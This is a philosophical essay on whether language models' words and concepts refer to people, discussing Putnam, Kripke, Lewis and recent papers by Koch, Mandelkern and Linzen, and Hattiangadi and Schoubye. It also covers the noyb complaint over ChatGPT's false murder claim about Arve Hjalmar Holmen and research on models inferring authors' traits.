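The mathematician Max Newman raised the general form of this problem in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that we would then know almost nothing about it, because any large enough collection of things can be given any structure.

The proof is short. Let D be a model's concepts and R a relation among them, such as "lies close to". Take any collection W with at least as many members as D, and pair each concept a with a different member f(a). Then define a new relation on those members:

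R* = {(f(a), f(b)) : a stands in R to b}

Suppose we pair each concept a with a different object f(a), and define a relation R* so that f(a) stands in R* to f(b) exactly when a stands in R to b. The objects then match the concepts perfectly, by definition. For example, suppose a model's concepts of a nurse and a patient lie close together, and its concept of a coconut lies far from both. Three spoons can match this structure, wherever they are, if we call the first two "close*" and say that neither is close* to the third. So if we say only that *some* relation among people matches a model's concepts, we are saying only that there are enough people.

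This doesn't make the experiments trivial. Patel and Pavlick compared GPT-3's answers with distances between RGB codes, which were fixed in advance, and the match disappeared when they scrambled the names. But they chose which relation to test. Other relations, including the rotated ones, fit the same concepts equally well, so even a perfect match can't determine which one the concepts are about. If a model's concepts refer to people, something besides the match has to make people the relevant things to compare them with.

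### Swapping people with their files

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that adding more true sentences would not settle what words refer to. Sentences about people having parents and falling ill might seem to rule out the possibility that "people" refers to spoons, since spoons do neither. But *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) explains that Putnam's *permutation argument* rearranges the existing objects, without adding new ones, and adjusts the interpretation of the language so that the same sentences stay true.

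Suppose that every person has exactly one written file. Let h be the operation that swaps each person with that person's file and leaves everything else alone, so that h(Maria) is Maria's file and h(Maria's file) is Maria. Now reinterpret the language by two rules:

- A name that referred to x now refers to h(x).
- A predicate now applies to x exactly when it used to apply to h(x). A relation now holds between x and y exactly when it used to hold between h(x) and h(y).

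| Sentence | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading | Still true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria is human." | Maria is one of the human beings. | Maria's file is one of the things whose swap partners are human beings, namely the people's files. | Yes |
| "Maria is in bed four." | Maria lies in bed four. | Maria's file stands in a new relation to bed four, which holds because Maria lies there. | Yes |
| "No human is a file." | Nothing is both a human being and a file. | "Human" applies to people's files and "file" applies to people, and nothing is both. | Yes |

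The last sentence stays true because the word "file" has changed its meaning along with the word "human". False sentences also stay false. For example, "Maria is a file" would now be true only if Maria's file were a person. Longer sentences built from these with words such as "not", "and" and "every" stay true or false as before. So even if a model learned every true sentence about people, those sentences would all still be true if "human" stood for files.

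Putnam's example swapped cats with cherries, and nobody seriously suspects that "cat" means cherries. The swap with files is harder to dismiss for a language model, because it was trained on text much like those files.

The swapped reading is stranger than the worry that a model's concepts are about charts, because it counts Maria's file as "in pain" whenever Maria is in pain, whatever the file says. Editing the file would therefore not make the sentence "Maria is comfortable" true, and a system that tried to make it true would still have to make Maria comfortable. The reading that would cause practical trouble takes "in pain" to mean "recorded as being in pain", which disagrees with the ordinary reading whenever the record is wrong. The permutation argument does not directly support that reading. It does show that true sentences alone cannot guarantee reference to people, which is enough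 to defeat the strongest version of the structural view.

### What could break the tie

The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam in the 1980s that some candidates are better suited to be referents than others. Things that share a *natural* property resemble each other in a way that doesn't depend on how anyone describes them. Electrons form a natural group, unlike a mix of electrons and teacups. According to Lewis, a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits the way people use it.

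Lewis's reply gives people an advantage over files, because human beings share an anatomy and an ancestry, while a file might be a paper folder or a row in a database. The swapped meaning of "in pain" does even worse, because one can explain it only by mentioning pain, people and the swap. The reply would help a text-only model as much as it helps the nurse, since it doesn't require contact with anyone, so it is the best hope for someone who wants to keep the structural view with only a small addition.

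The appeal to naturalness isn't decisive, because naturalness has to be weighed against how well a candidate fits the model's use of the concept, and there is no agreed way to do this. If a model uses one concept for both Maria and Anna Karenina, "figure described in a text" may fit that use better than "living human being", even though it is a much less natural group. The appeal is also weaker for "patient" and "nurse", which are social roles rather than biological kinds.

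Another way to break the tie is to require a causal link between words and their referents. *Structure and Categoricity* suggests that an acceptable interpretation has to respect such causal constraints. The nurse says "Maria is in pain" because Maria groaned, not because of the file, so this requirement rules out the swap for the nurse.

Putnam answered both proposals by saying that a principle such as "words refer to what causes their use" is *just more theory*. It adds another sentence, and the swap can reinterpret "causes" and "refer" as easily as it reinterprets "human". The usual response, which Lewis gave in defence of naturalness, is that the constraint applies whether or not anyone accepts a sentence stating it. The causal constraint depends on whether Maria in fact caused the nurse's words, and reinterpreting the word "cause" doesn't change that. This seems a good response, since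 otherwise no fact about the world could help determine what a word refers to.

The causal requirement gives a less definite result for a language model. It excludes the spoons, which played no part in producing the model's concept of a patient, but it doesn't exclude files. Maria affected the model only through what people wrote, so the writing is the nearer cause. Someone who wants to say the concept is about people still needs a reason why it refers to them rather than to the files.

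Accepting the causal reply also means giving up the claim that structure is enough. If causal history helps determine whom a concept refers to, rich structure may matter less than it first appeared. The pharmacist can ask about Maria while knowing little that distinguishes her from other patients.

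## The view that reference is inherited from the authors of the text

The pharmacist who has never met Maria can refer to her because he or she got the name from a prescription and uses it for whoever the prescriber was writing about. This explanation relies on *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends on its history and surroundings, not only on what its user believes or has experienced. A language model also gets its words from people, many of whom had met the people they wrote about. Externalists therefore ask whether a model can inherit reference as the pharmacist does.

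### Kripke on names

Many philosophers once held that a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. On this *descriptivist* view, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, "Gödel" might refer to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, points out that the view would be hard to apply to language models. A model processes countless statements about Barack Obama, and it is hard to see how it could determine which of them belong to the meaning of his name.

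Saul Kripke attacked descriptivism in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asks us to suppose that an unknown man called Schmidt really found the proof, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. If descriptivism were true, people who had heard only this about Gödel would have been talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel". Kripke thought they were plainly talking about Gödel and had a false belief about him.

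Kripke suggested instead that a name refers to someone through a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, who pass the name on to others. Someone at the far end of the chain may have heard of Richard Feynman in a marketplace and know only that he is a famous physicist. This person could not tell Feynman from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann, but still refers to Feynman when using his name, because the chain began with him.

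The account has two parts, which Koch calls reference-fixing and reference-transmission. Somebody first attaches the name to its bearer, usually in the bearer's presence, and others then pass it on. Kripke added that whoever receives a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark, their new use of it doesn't refer to the emperor.

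### Putnam on kinds

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for general words in the 1970s. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Its inhabitants speak what sounds like English and call this liquid "water". Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both had the same beliefs about what they drank. Even so, "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community used the word for.

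Many people know nothing that distinguishes an elm from a beech, to take another of Putnam's examples. If such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when this person says it. Putnam explains this by saying that ordinary speakers defer to experts, using the word for whatever the experts use it for.

Twin Earth also bears on the problem of swapping people with their files. Suppose one model is trained on Earth's writing and another on Twin Earth's, and the two texts match letter for letter. The models would have identical weights and concept structures. If Putnam is right about "water", and if models inherit reference at all, the word would still refer to a different liquid in each model. So examining a model would not be enough to discover what its words refer to.

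### Luke and the language model

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to models through Luke, the logic student whose text message they compare with the ants' trail. Luke had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he read a very short article. It consisted of one false sentence, which credited Peano with Gödel's proof. Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Their argument has five steps:

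1. Luke's message is false, and it is false about Peano. So his word "Peano" refers to Peano.
2. Luke has no experience of Peano and could not tell him from Gödel. His only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. So reference does not depend on experience, on an ability to tell people apart or on accurate beliefs.
3. Luke's word differs from the ants' trail in its history, which leads back through other people's uses to Peano himself.
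4. A model trained on the same article receives a word with the same history.
5. If the model belongs to the community of speakers in the right way, its word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano too.

Mandelkern and Linzen grant that Luke has some trivial beliefs, such as that his own speech community calls this man "Peano". Following Kripke, they argue that Luke could easily be wrong if he also inferred that Peano's contemporaries called him that, because the name might have come later. Even then, Luke would still be talking about Peano.

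This argument gives a different kind of answer to the octopus story, which Bender and Koller use to ask what a learner could work out about the world from the form of language. Luke hasn't worked anything out, but his word refers because of where it came from, whether or not he can trace its origins. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model's inputs are likewise "forms with particular histories of referential use", and that these histories can connect words to people even if the model has no access to them.

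The weak point is the condition in the fifth step. Mandelkern and Linzen's evidence that models belong to the speech community is that models use language in apparently ordinary ways, which makes them look more like Luke than like the ants. They call this evidence *prima facie*, meaning that it counts unless something outweighs it. They also consider whether members of the community must be able to draw suitable inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". They don't see this as a special difficulty for models, since connections between words are what models learn best.

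Mandelkern and Linzen end with a person in much the same position as a model. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the world is a screen on which he can read and send messages. Over time he learns to use it well. He writes "Get me out of here!" and repeats the mistake about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that Izzy has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference. It gives less support to the claim that a model refers, because readers may attribute intentions to Izzy on the grounds that he is a human being who wants to get out.

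Mandelkern and Linzen limit their claim to a model's words, not the model as a speaker, and don't claim decisive proof even about the words. They leave open whether a model can have the minimal intention to go along with its community's usage. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply from the internalist position that meaning lies in the speaker's mind rather than in a word's history.

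### Training as a link in the chain

Koch tries to fill the gap in the fifth step. He argues that many of the expressions models produce refer to the same things as when people use them. He assumes, citing a broad consensus, that models have no mental states in the sense that people do, and notes that this makes his task harder.

Koch says that the purpose of Kripke's condition about intentions is to ensure continuity, so that a person who picks up a name goes on using it for the same bearer. People usually ensure this by intending to follow the speaker they learned the name from. In a model, the design of the training ensures it, because next-token prediction adjusts the model until it uses words as the people who wrote its training text used them. The model does not switch partway through training to using "Napoleon" as the name of an aardvark. Koch accepts that developers could build a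 system that departed from human usage, but says that they have not done so.

This is a reasonable account of what training does to words in general, but people's names are a harder case because so many people share them. Training text mentions thousands of women called Maria, and learning how writers use "Maria" does not by itself enable a model to distinguish between them. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar problem with "kiwi", which may be a bird or a fruit. They note that a model's internal vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense, and that the surrounding words usually show which sense is meant. Context can also show which Maria is meant, as when a nurse's notes mention bed four. Without such context, there may be no single chain connecting an output about "Maria" to a particular woman.

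Koch says that a model could also inherit a name's reference from a user during a conversation, as when the nurse types Maria's name into a chat and the model uses it in its reply. Most models don't learn permanently from their users' messages, so this link would last only as long as the chat.

Koch also considers a rival theory from the philosopher Gareth Evans, on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information that a speaker associates with it. For Evans, that information consists of beliefs and similar mental states. Koch proposes that a language model's counterpart is its stored data about which words surround the name. People wrote those words because of what they knew about somebody, and on this view the name refers to whoever was the main source of that knowledge.

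This version comes closest to covering a model's concepts as well as its words, since the stored data are inside the model. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models inherit reference but argues that a chain of uses is only half of an explanation, because it does not explain how a model selects what matters about Paris, France, while leaving out Paris, Texas. Rhee thinks this depends on a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, inferences and corrections that people associate with an expression, and that training turns this profile into numerical relations.

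### Whether "human" is a word learned from samples

The concept of a person is general, unlike a name, which picks out an individual. To cover general words, Koch uses Kripke's account of "gold". Kripke imagined people introducing the word by pointing to some pieces of metal and declaring that gold is whatever substance almost all the pieces are made of. The word then covers anything made of the same substance, even if nobody knows what makes it the same. Speakers pass "gold" along a chain, just as they do with a name.

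The philosopher Christian Nimtz calls words that work this way *paradigm terms*. What such a word applies to depends on a relation of sameness, on a sample and on what the sample is actually like. Koch doesn't discuss "human", but it seems to fit the same pattern as "water":

| Word | Relation | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| "Water" | Is the same liquid as | The liquid in these rivers and cups |
| "Human" | Is the same kind of creature as | Almost all of these individuals |

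One sign of a paradigm term is that a whole community can be wrong about what makes something a member of the kind. "Human" passes this test, since people used the word long before anyone knew about evolution or DNA. A community can also be wrong about who belongs. Some societies denied that the people they enslaved were fully human. If "human" means "the same kind of creature as these", those societies misapplied their own word, because the people they excluded were the same kind of creature as themselves.

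If patterns of use determined what a word covers, a model that learned "human" from enough of such societies' texts might end up with a word that excludes some people. But if the model inherits "human" as a paradigm term, the word covers everyone of the same kind as the original sample, including people the texts insult.

The samples for "human" were the people whom speakers lived among when they used and taught the word. Nobody held a ceremony to introduce it, and Kripke admitted that such ceremonies are partly a fiction. Michael Devitt allows a word to be grounded many times, so on his view a midwife who announces a birth or a nurse who meets a new patient adds to the sample. Unlike with "gold", the speakers are themselves samples. The model supplied none of the samples and, on Koch's view, did not need to.

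The account also helps with fictional characters. A model may have one concept that covers both Maria and Anna Karenina, which made it look like a concept of figures in texts. But Tolstoy borrowed the word "woman", whose samples were living women, and its use in novels doesn't change what it refers to. This is a good answer for the word, but it is less convincing for the model's internal state, which was shaped by all the training data, including fiction.

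Koch follows Nimtz and the philosopher Sally Haslanger in extending the account to words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard", a position in basketball. The account would presumably also cover "patient". Whether it covers "person" is less clear, because lawyers apply the word to companies and philosophers disagree about whether a person must have a human body. Even the humans in a sample have many things in common besides being human, so someone has to explain which of these the word picks out.

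### The complaint about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

A complaint by the data protection group noyb (2025) describes a real case. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who holds no public office and has no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. It replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to kill a third son. None of this had happened. But Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb says that the ages in the story were about as far apart as those of his real children.

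On 20 March 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and retrain the model to give accurate ones, citing a European data protection rule that personal data must be accurate. OpenAI responded that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT, according to BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The updated version searches the web when users ask about a person, and noyb acknowledges in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. Ireland's regulator later took over as lead authority, and noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing it.

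As with ChatGPT's invented quotations from Amanda Guinzburg's essays, calling the answer inaccurate assumes that it is about something real, in this case Holmen. If the name referred to no one, the answer would be like the ants' trail and could not be false about him. If it referred to a character, the answer might be true in the character's story. If it referred to a written record, the answer would be about something that cannot commit murder.

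The case also has the same form as Kripke's story about Gödel. Suppose another man in Trondheim had committed exactly these crimes. Descriptivism implies that "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" in ChatGPT's answer would then refer to this other man, since he fits the description, and that the answer would be true. But OpenAI could hardly defend itself by finding such a man, because the answer would still be about Holmen and would still be false.

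A sceptic can say that ChatGPT produced a string of characters and its readers did the referring, just as people who read an omen in an eagle's flight supply all of its meaning. The readers took the string to be about Holmen and could have formed false beliefs about him. Holmen said that what scared him most was that "someone could read this output and believe it is true", which fits the sceptic's account quite well. The sceptic doesn't have to excuse OpenAI, because a company can be responsible for this kind of harm whether or not its product refers to anyone.

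Ants would be very unlikely to produce someone's home town and number of sons, so the true details may count against this redescription, but nobody knows how they got into the answer. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions*, noyb searched newspaper archives and found no link between Holmen's name and a murder case. Holmen had asked ChatGPT about his brother earlier in the same chat, and noyb has not released the full conversation. The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. The details may have come from training text, from Holmen's own messages or, in part, from lucky guesses.

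This uncertainty doesn't matter much for Koch's account of the name. Holmen typed his own name into the question, so ChatGPT could have borrowed it from him even if no training text had mentioned him. That seems to explain why the answer was false about Holmen in particular better than the sceptic's account does. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT had a concept of Holmen. ChatGPT may only have combined a Norwegian name with the way newspapers write about family murders. In that case, its words were about him even though no lasting state inside the model was.

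### People as authors of the text

The Decoder mentions another case, in which Microsoft's Copilot presented Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had only reported on. His name appeared alongside those crimes because he wrote about them.

Bernklau's case illustrates a second chain from people to text. The first chain runs from the person described, through the writer, to the words. The second starts with the writer, whatever the text is about, and the octopus could learn about the senders this way from their messages. In Maria's chart, the nurse's spelling, abbreviations and turns of phrase are evidence about the nurse. Researchers concerned mostly with privacy have measured how much of this kind of evidence language models can use.

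In the usual test, a model reads one author's comments and guesses something about that person. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a prompt in which the model plays an expert investigator and is given one person's Reddit comments. The model reasons about the content and the language, then makes three guesses. The prompt is adapted from work by Robin Staab and colleagues, who tried this in 2023 on the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and one of its three guesses was right about 95 per cent. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre Melbourne is known for, and the model names the city.

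*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) uses a similar test for eight traits: age, gender, place of birth, current location, education, income, occupation and relationship status. It tells the model to use context and style as well as explicit identifiers, and runs the same prompts on the original texts and anonymised versions. By October 2026, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) treated it as well established that models infer such traits at scale.

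Models can also help identify individual authors. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) combined a language model's reasoning with *stylometry*, the statistical study of writing style, to work out who had written news articles. They report high accuracy on large collections, especially when the system could also consult a database. They then used the system's reasoning to guide rewrites that made the authors harder to identify but preserved the articles' meaning. This suggests that the two chains can be separated, since a rewrite can hide the journalist without changing what the article says about its subjects.

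These successes don't show that a model has a concept of the individual author, because it might only recognise a type of writer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tests this with texts whose authors' ages are on record and whose style doesn't match those ages. In ordinary data, older people often write more formally, so a model that only recognised formal writing would seem to recognise age. With these texts, six leading models assigned authors the wrong ages. Their confidence was also poorly matched to their accuracy, and they didn't correct their mistakes when they explained their answers.

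The same paper describes a 2025 experiment by Wyss and Overdorf on identifying who wrote social media posts. They found no measurable demographic bias when the true author was among the candidates. When they removed the true author, the wrong answers tended to name people from that author's demographic group. One would expect this from a system that recognises kinds of people more reliably than particular people. The result resembles findings from comparisons with vision models, which share broad categories with language models but organise the detail differently.

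Something can also carry information about a person without referring to them. An untidy entry in Maria's chart may show that the nurse was in a hurry, but it doesn't refer to the nurse. When a researcher asks a model for "the author's age", the word "author" in the model's reply can inherit its reference from the question. That doesn't settle whether the internal state behind the model's guess is about the author or about a style.

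The second chain does help the inheritance view in one respect. A model that knew people only through descriptions would know only what writers chose to mention. But people also wrote the text, so their habits and mistakes left evidence that nobody set out to record. A model could learn something about how people lose patience from arguments in comment threads, even if no commenter described it. This advantage shrinks as models write more of the text used to train later models. If Koch is right, a name can still pass down the first chain through a machine, but a page written by a machine has no human author whose traits it could reveal.

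### Ostertag's objection

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, rejects what he calls *naive externalism*, the view that a word's history is enough to explain what it refers to. He says that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse this view but treat it as a promising way to argue that models' words refer.

Ostertag's argument depends on what counts as an explanation. Suppose that John gets paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, while José and Maryan do not. John's untreated syphilis explains why he got paresis and they didn't, because they didn't have syphilis. It would not explain the difference if all three had untreated syphilis. Ostertag holds that explaining why one thing happened rather than another means citing something that made a difference.

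The word's history explains why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because H₂O played a part in that history and XYZ didn't. But history can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Every sample of H₂O contains oxygen, so whenever H₂O played a part in the word's history, oxygen did too.

Ostertag considers whether deferring to chemists could help. Perhaps chemists use "water" only in the presence of pure H₂O, and never single out pure oxygen in this way. But chemists also ask for a glass of water at lunch, so ordinary speakers would have to defer only to chemists' scientific usage. Even that usage varies, since a chemist may want ordinary water to warm a flask and water with a particular mix of isotopes for a sensitive measurement. Ostertag doubts that speakers could defer to the right uses without the beliefs and abilities that naive externalism was meant to make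 unnecessary.

The same problem arises with words for people. Whenever a nurse meets Maria and says her name, Maria's face is there too. Every sample of humans is also a sample of mammals. A word's history alone doesn't explain why "Maria" refers to the woman rather than her face, or why "human" doesn't cover dogs.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not appear to have published a reply. Their paper contains the beginnings of one, since they say only that history can "largely" determine reference and give deference a role too. A defender could also use Koch's distinction between fixing reference and passing it on. Maria's parents wanted a name for their daughter, not for her face, and people who first needed a word for water wanted something to drink. Those interests settled what the words referred to. Later users, such as the pharmacist, can borrow that reference without having to decide whether "Maria"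 refers to a woman or a face.

This reply gives up naive externalism, because it uses human intentions to explain reference. But these are the intentions of the people who introduced the words, so it doesn't follow that a model needs any of its own. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models had the right intentions, or if borrowing a word did not require deference. But he calls this "a big if" and doubts whether either condition holds. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* points out that Kripke himself required a *deferential intention*, an intention to use a word with the same reference as the people one learned it from. The inheritance view therefore depends most on Koch's claim that training can take the place of this intention.

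## The objection that a model intends to refer to no one

Kripke required anyone who borrows a name from another speaker to intend to refer to the same thing that speaker did. The pharmacist meets this condition without effort when asking how Maria is, but a language model might fail it because it has no intentions.

The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye develop this objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

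1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot have those intentions.
3. Therefore, what language models produce has no literal meaning.

If the argument is sound, the sentence "The patient is in pain" on the nurse's screen isn't about anything, including Maria or her chart.

### Why meaning might need intentions

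Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees a baseball bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and would naturally take her to mean a baseball bat, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, and they conclude that her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant.

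Pronouns raise the same problem, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." "She" could be Maya, or it could be Sita, who may have needed the glasses to see that far. On this view, only a speaker's intention can settle which, and a model intends to refer to no one, so if a model wrote these sentences, "she" would refer to nobody.

"Human" isn't ambiguous in this way, so the case that a model doesn't refer to anyone with it depends on a more general argument. Marks on a screen have meaning only by convention, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the speaker's intention determines which meaning it has, though speakers can't intend a meaning that they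 have no reason to expect their audience to recognise.

Small children use words without thinking about conventions, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow the intention to be implicit. Sita has one concept for bats the animals and another for bats the equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", that is enough for her to intend the animal. The concession is sensible, but it makes the premise about models harder to defend, because a model could then have such an intention just by having an internal state of the right kind that explains its output.

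### Why a model might lack them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that models have no such states. Tokens need not be units of meaning. For example, the letters "bat" become the same token in a zoology textbook and a cricket report. The kind of network behind most language models can also process protein sequences or brain scans, and they see nothing in its vectors that indicates the data are words. Training rewards only predicting tokens correctly. They say that any implicit beliefs a model has are about which tokens follow which.

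They also compare how a person and a model answer a question. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she thinks of the two places, remembers which train connects them and chooses words to express what she remembers. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one partly at random. Sita might have worded her answer differently, but any wording would have expressed the same thought, whereas a model that draws a different token may contradict the answer it would otherwise have given.

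The point about "bat" is weak. The letters enter the network as the same vector each time, but the network then adjusts that vector to fit the surrounding text, as it does with "kiwi". Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models also select between fine-grained senses of a word when they produce text. That looks much like Sita's two concepts, though it doesn't show that either state is about bats rather than about the words that tend to appear near "bat".

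The point about proteins would also wrongly imply that people can't think about what they see and hear. Nerve cells behind the eye and the ear send similar electrical impulses, and a single impulse contains no information about whether it came from light or sound. The remark about prediction is more serious, because it suggests that the model's states are about tokens instead.

### The answer to externalists

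Externalists might reply that Luke could refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree, but they deny that a word's history is enough by itself for a speaker to refer. In their version of the story, a student called Lucy acquires a concept of Peano from a web page, and her deference consists in this concept explaining her later uses of his name. If she named an aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept to explain her uses of the aardvark's name. They argue that a model has no concept of Peano that could explain its uses of his name in this way.

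Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply to the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. Much like Koch in his adaptation of Evans, Cappelen and Dever hold that a name can refer to the main source of the information a system received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of men are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of what a model has stored under that name, then on this view a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. This is the same difficulty as with the many Marias, which vectors that adjust to context reduce but don't remove. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that an effect doesn't usually represent its cause (a sunburn, for example, doesn't refer to the sun).

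They still have to explain why chatbots seem to say things and why people learn from them. They answer that readers supply an *ersatz meaning* by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot returns "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because that reading answers the question and is likely to be true. The reader gains a true belief, although on this view the sentence meant nothing. The sceptic about the Holmen case could say the same of ChatGPT's answer.

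### Which claim to give up

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as a choice among three claims that cannot all be true:

- Chatbots' output is meaningful.
- Output is meaningful only if whoever produces it has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the output is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever, in a 2025 book that Stone and Stojnić discuss, argue instead that chatbots do have intentions, and call ChatGPT a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". Stone and Stojnić object that this doesn't explain what ChatGPT's intentions would be, given what engineers know about how it works.

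Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions, even in people. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The answer is false and loses the point, even though the contestant never intended to say "rats". In another of their examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a school-age child and sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then gives a patient a test, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

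In their view, a word keeps its public meaning as long as the process that produced it selected that word, and it is that word because its history leads back to whoever coined it. This selection is largely unconscious in people, and in a model a trained network does it. They therefore disagree with Kripke about the aardvark called Napoleon. They think its owner has coined a new word that is spelled like the emperor's name, so the example doesn't show that an old word keeps its referent because of speakers' intentions.

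These examples are good evidence that a speaker doesn't need a separate intention for each word. They are weaker evidence that a system with no intentions at all could produce meaningful words, since the contestant was at least trying to say something in English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could argue that meaning requires at least this general intention.

Mandelkern and Linzen ask how much of an intention reference could reasonably require. On the version they call *thick*, a speaker must intend a word to refer to whoever fits the speaker's own substantive beliefs. Luke's case rules this out, because he referred to Peano even though his belief about Peano fitted Gödel. On the *thin* version, a speaker must intend the word to refer to whatever its history in the community makes it refer to. Even this cannot require explicit thoughts about history or communities, or children could not refer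 to anyone.

The remaining question is whether a model can have this thin, implicit intention. Mandelkern and Linzen say that Luke obviously has it, ants obviously don't, and models are a much harder case. Intending might require consciousness, an understanding of other minds or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, but warn against demanding more of models than of children. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that an intention can be this lightweight. They object that a general intention to go along with the community can't determine which kind of bat or which Maria a speaker means.

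### Green's alternative and Koch's rejoinder

Koch originally argued that the design of a model's training plays the role that intentions play in people. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy "needlessly controversial". The strategy depends on the claim that developers build models to apply words in "just the same way" as the training texts do. But people do not appear to learn words by placing them in a vector space according to statistics. A person can also look at a beach ball and call it red, which a text-only model cannot do. Green adds that Koch's account covers names and words for kinds, but not words such as "every" and "might".

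Green's own account starts from what J. L. Austin, the founder of speech act theory, called a *phatic act*, which is uttering words as parts of a language with a grammar. Someone can do this without knowing what the words mean. Green imagines uttering the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks") knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. Green may then have said something true without knowing what it was. If dust settled into the same letters, they would not be words, because grammar would have played no part in producing them. Models are sensitive to grammar, so in Green's view they produce real words with their ordinary meanings. A model's word "human" would then refer to human beings, even if the model understands nothing and means nothing by it.

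In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he was describing what developers build models to do, and never claimed that models work like human minds. He adds that intentions matter in people because people are free to start using a name for something else. He argues that a model lacks this freedom, so its design can guarantee continuity instead.

He then argues that Green's account needs intentions after all. Austin required a speaker to utter words *as* belonging to a language, which Koch takes to mean intending them to belong to it. A cough that happens to sound like "go" is not the word "go". Koch also makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and supposes that someone has it. He has no connection to this person, so he would not refer to them by uttering the name, however good his grammar was.

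The cough is a poor counterexample, since grammar plays no part in producing a cough and Green's own condition already excludes it. The invented name is a better one, because competence in grammar can't connect a name to one person rather than another, so Green seems to need a history of use as well. But Koch requires an intention to speak English, and if training can replace the intention to follow earlier users of a name, it is hard to see why it couldn't also replace the intention to speak their language. The two accounts may work better together, with sensitivity to grammar explaining why the output contains the English word "human", and history explaining why that word applies to people.

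### Borrowing the designers' intentions

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, accepts that a model's sentences can be true or false but rejects Koch's explanation. Training uses a post as data about which words follow which, not as a statement about somebody, much as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in Kant without caring what Kant was saying. Wheeler concludes that a model is not part of the chains of communication through which people pass on names.

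Wheeler holds that a language model's words refer because of what its designers intended. He calls this kind of reference *derivative*. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, to which their bank sends messages addressed to "SAMUEL". No employee has either man in mind, but each message is still for one of them in particular, because the bank and its customers take part in a system set up to work that way. A thermostat can likewise display the correct temperature without intending anything, because its makers designed it to. On his account, if a perfect copy of ChatGPT came into existence by accident, with no designers and no training on human writing, its sentences would not be true or false.

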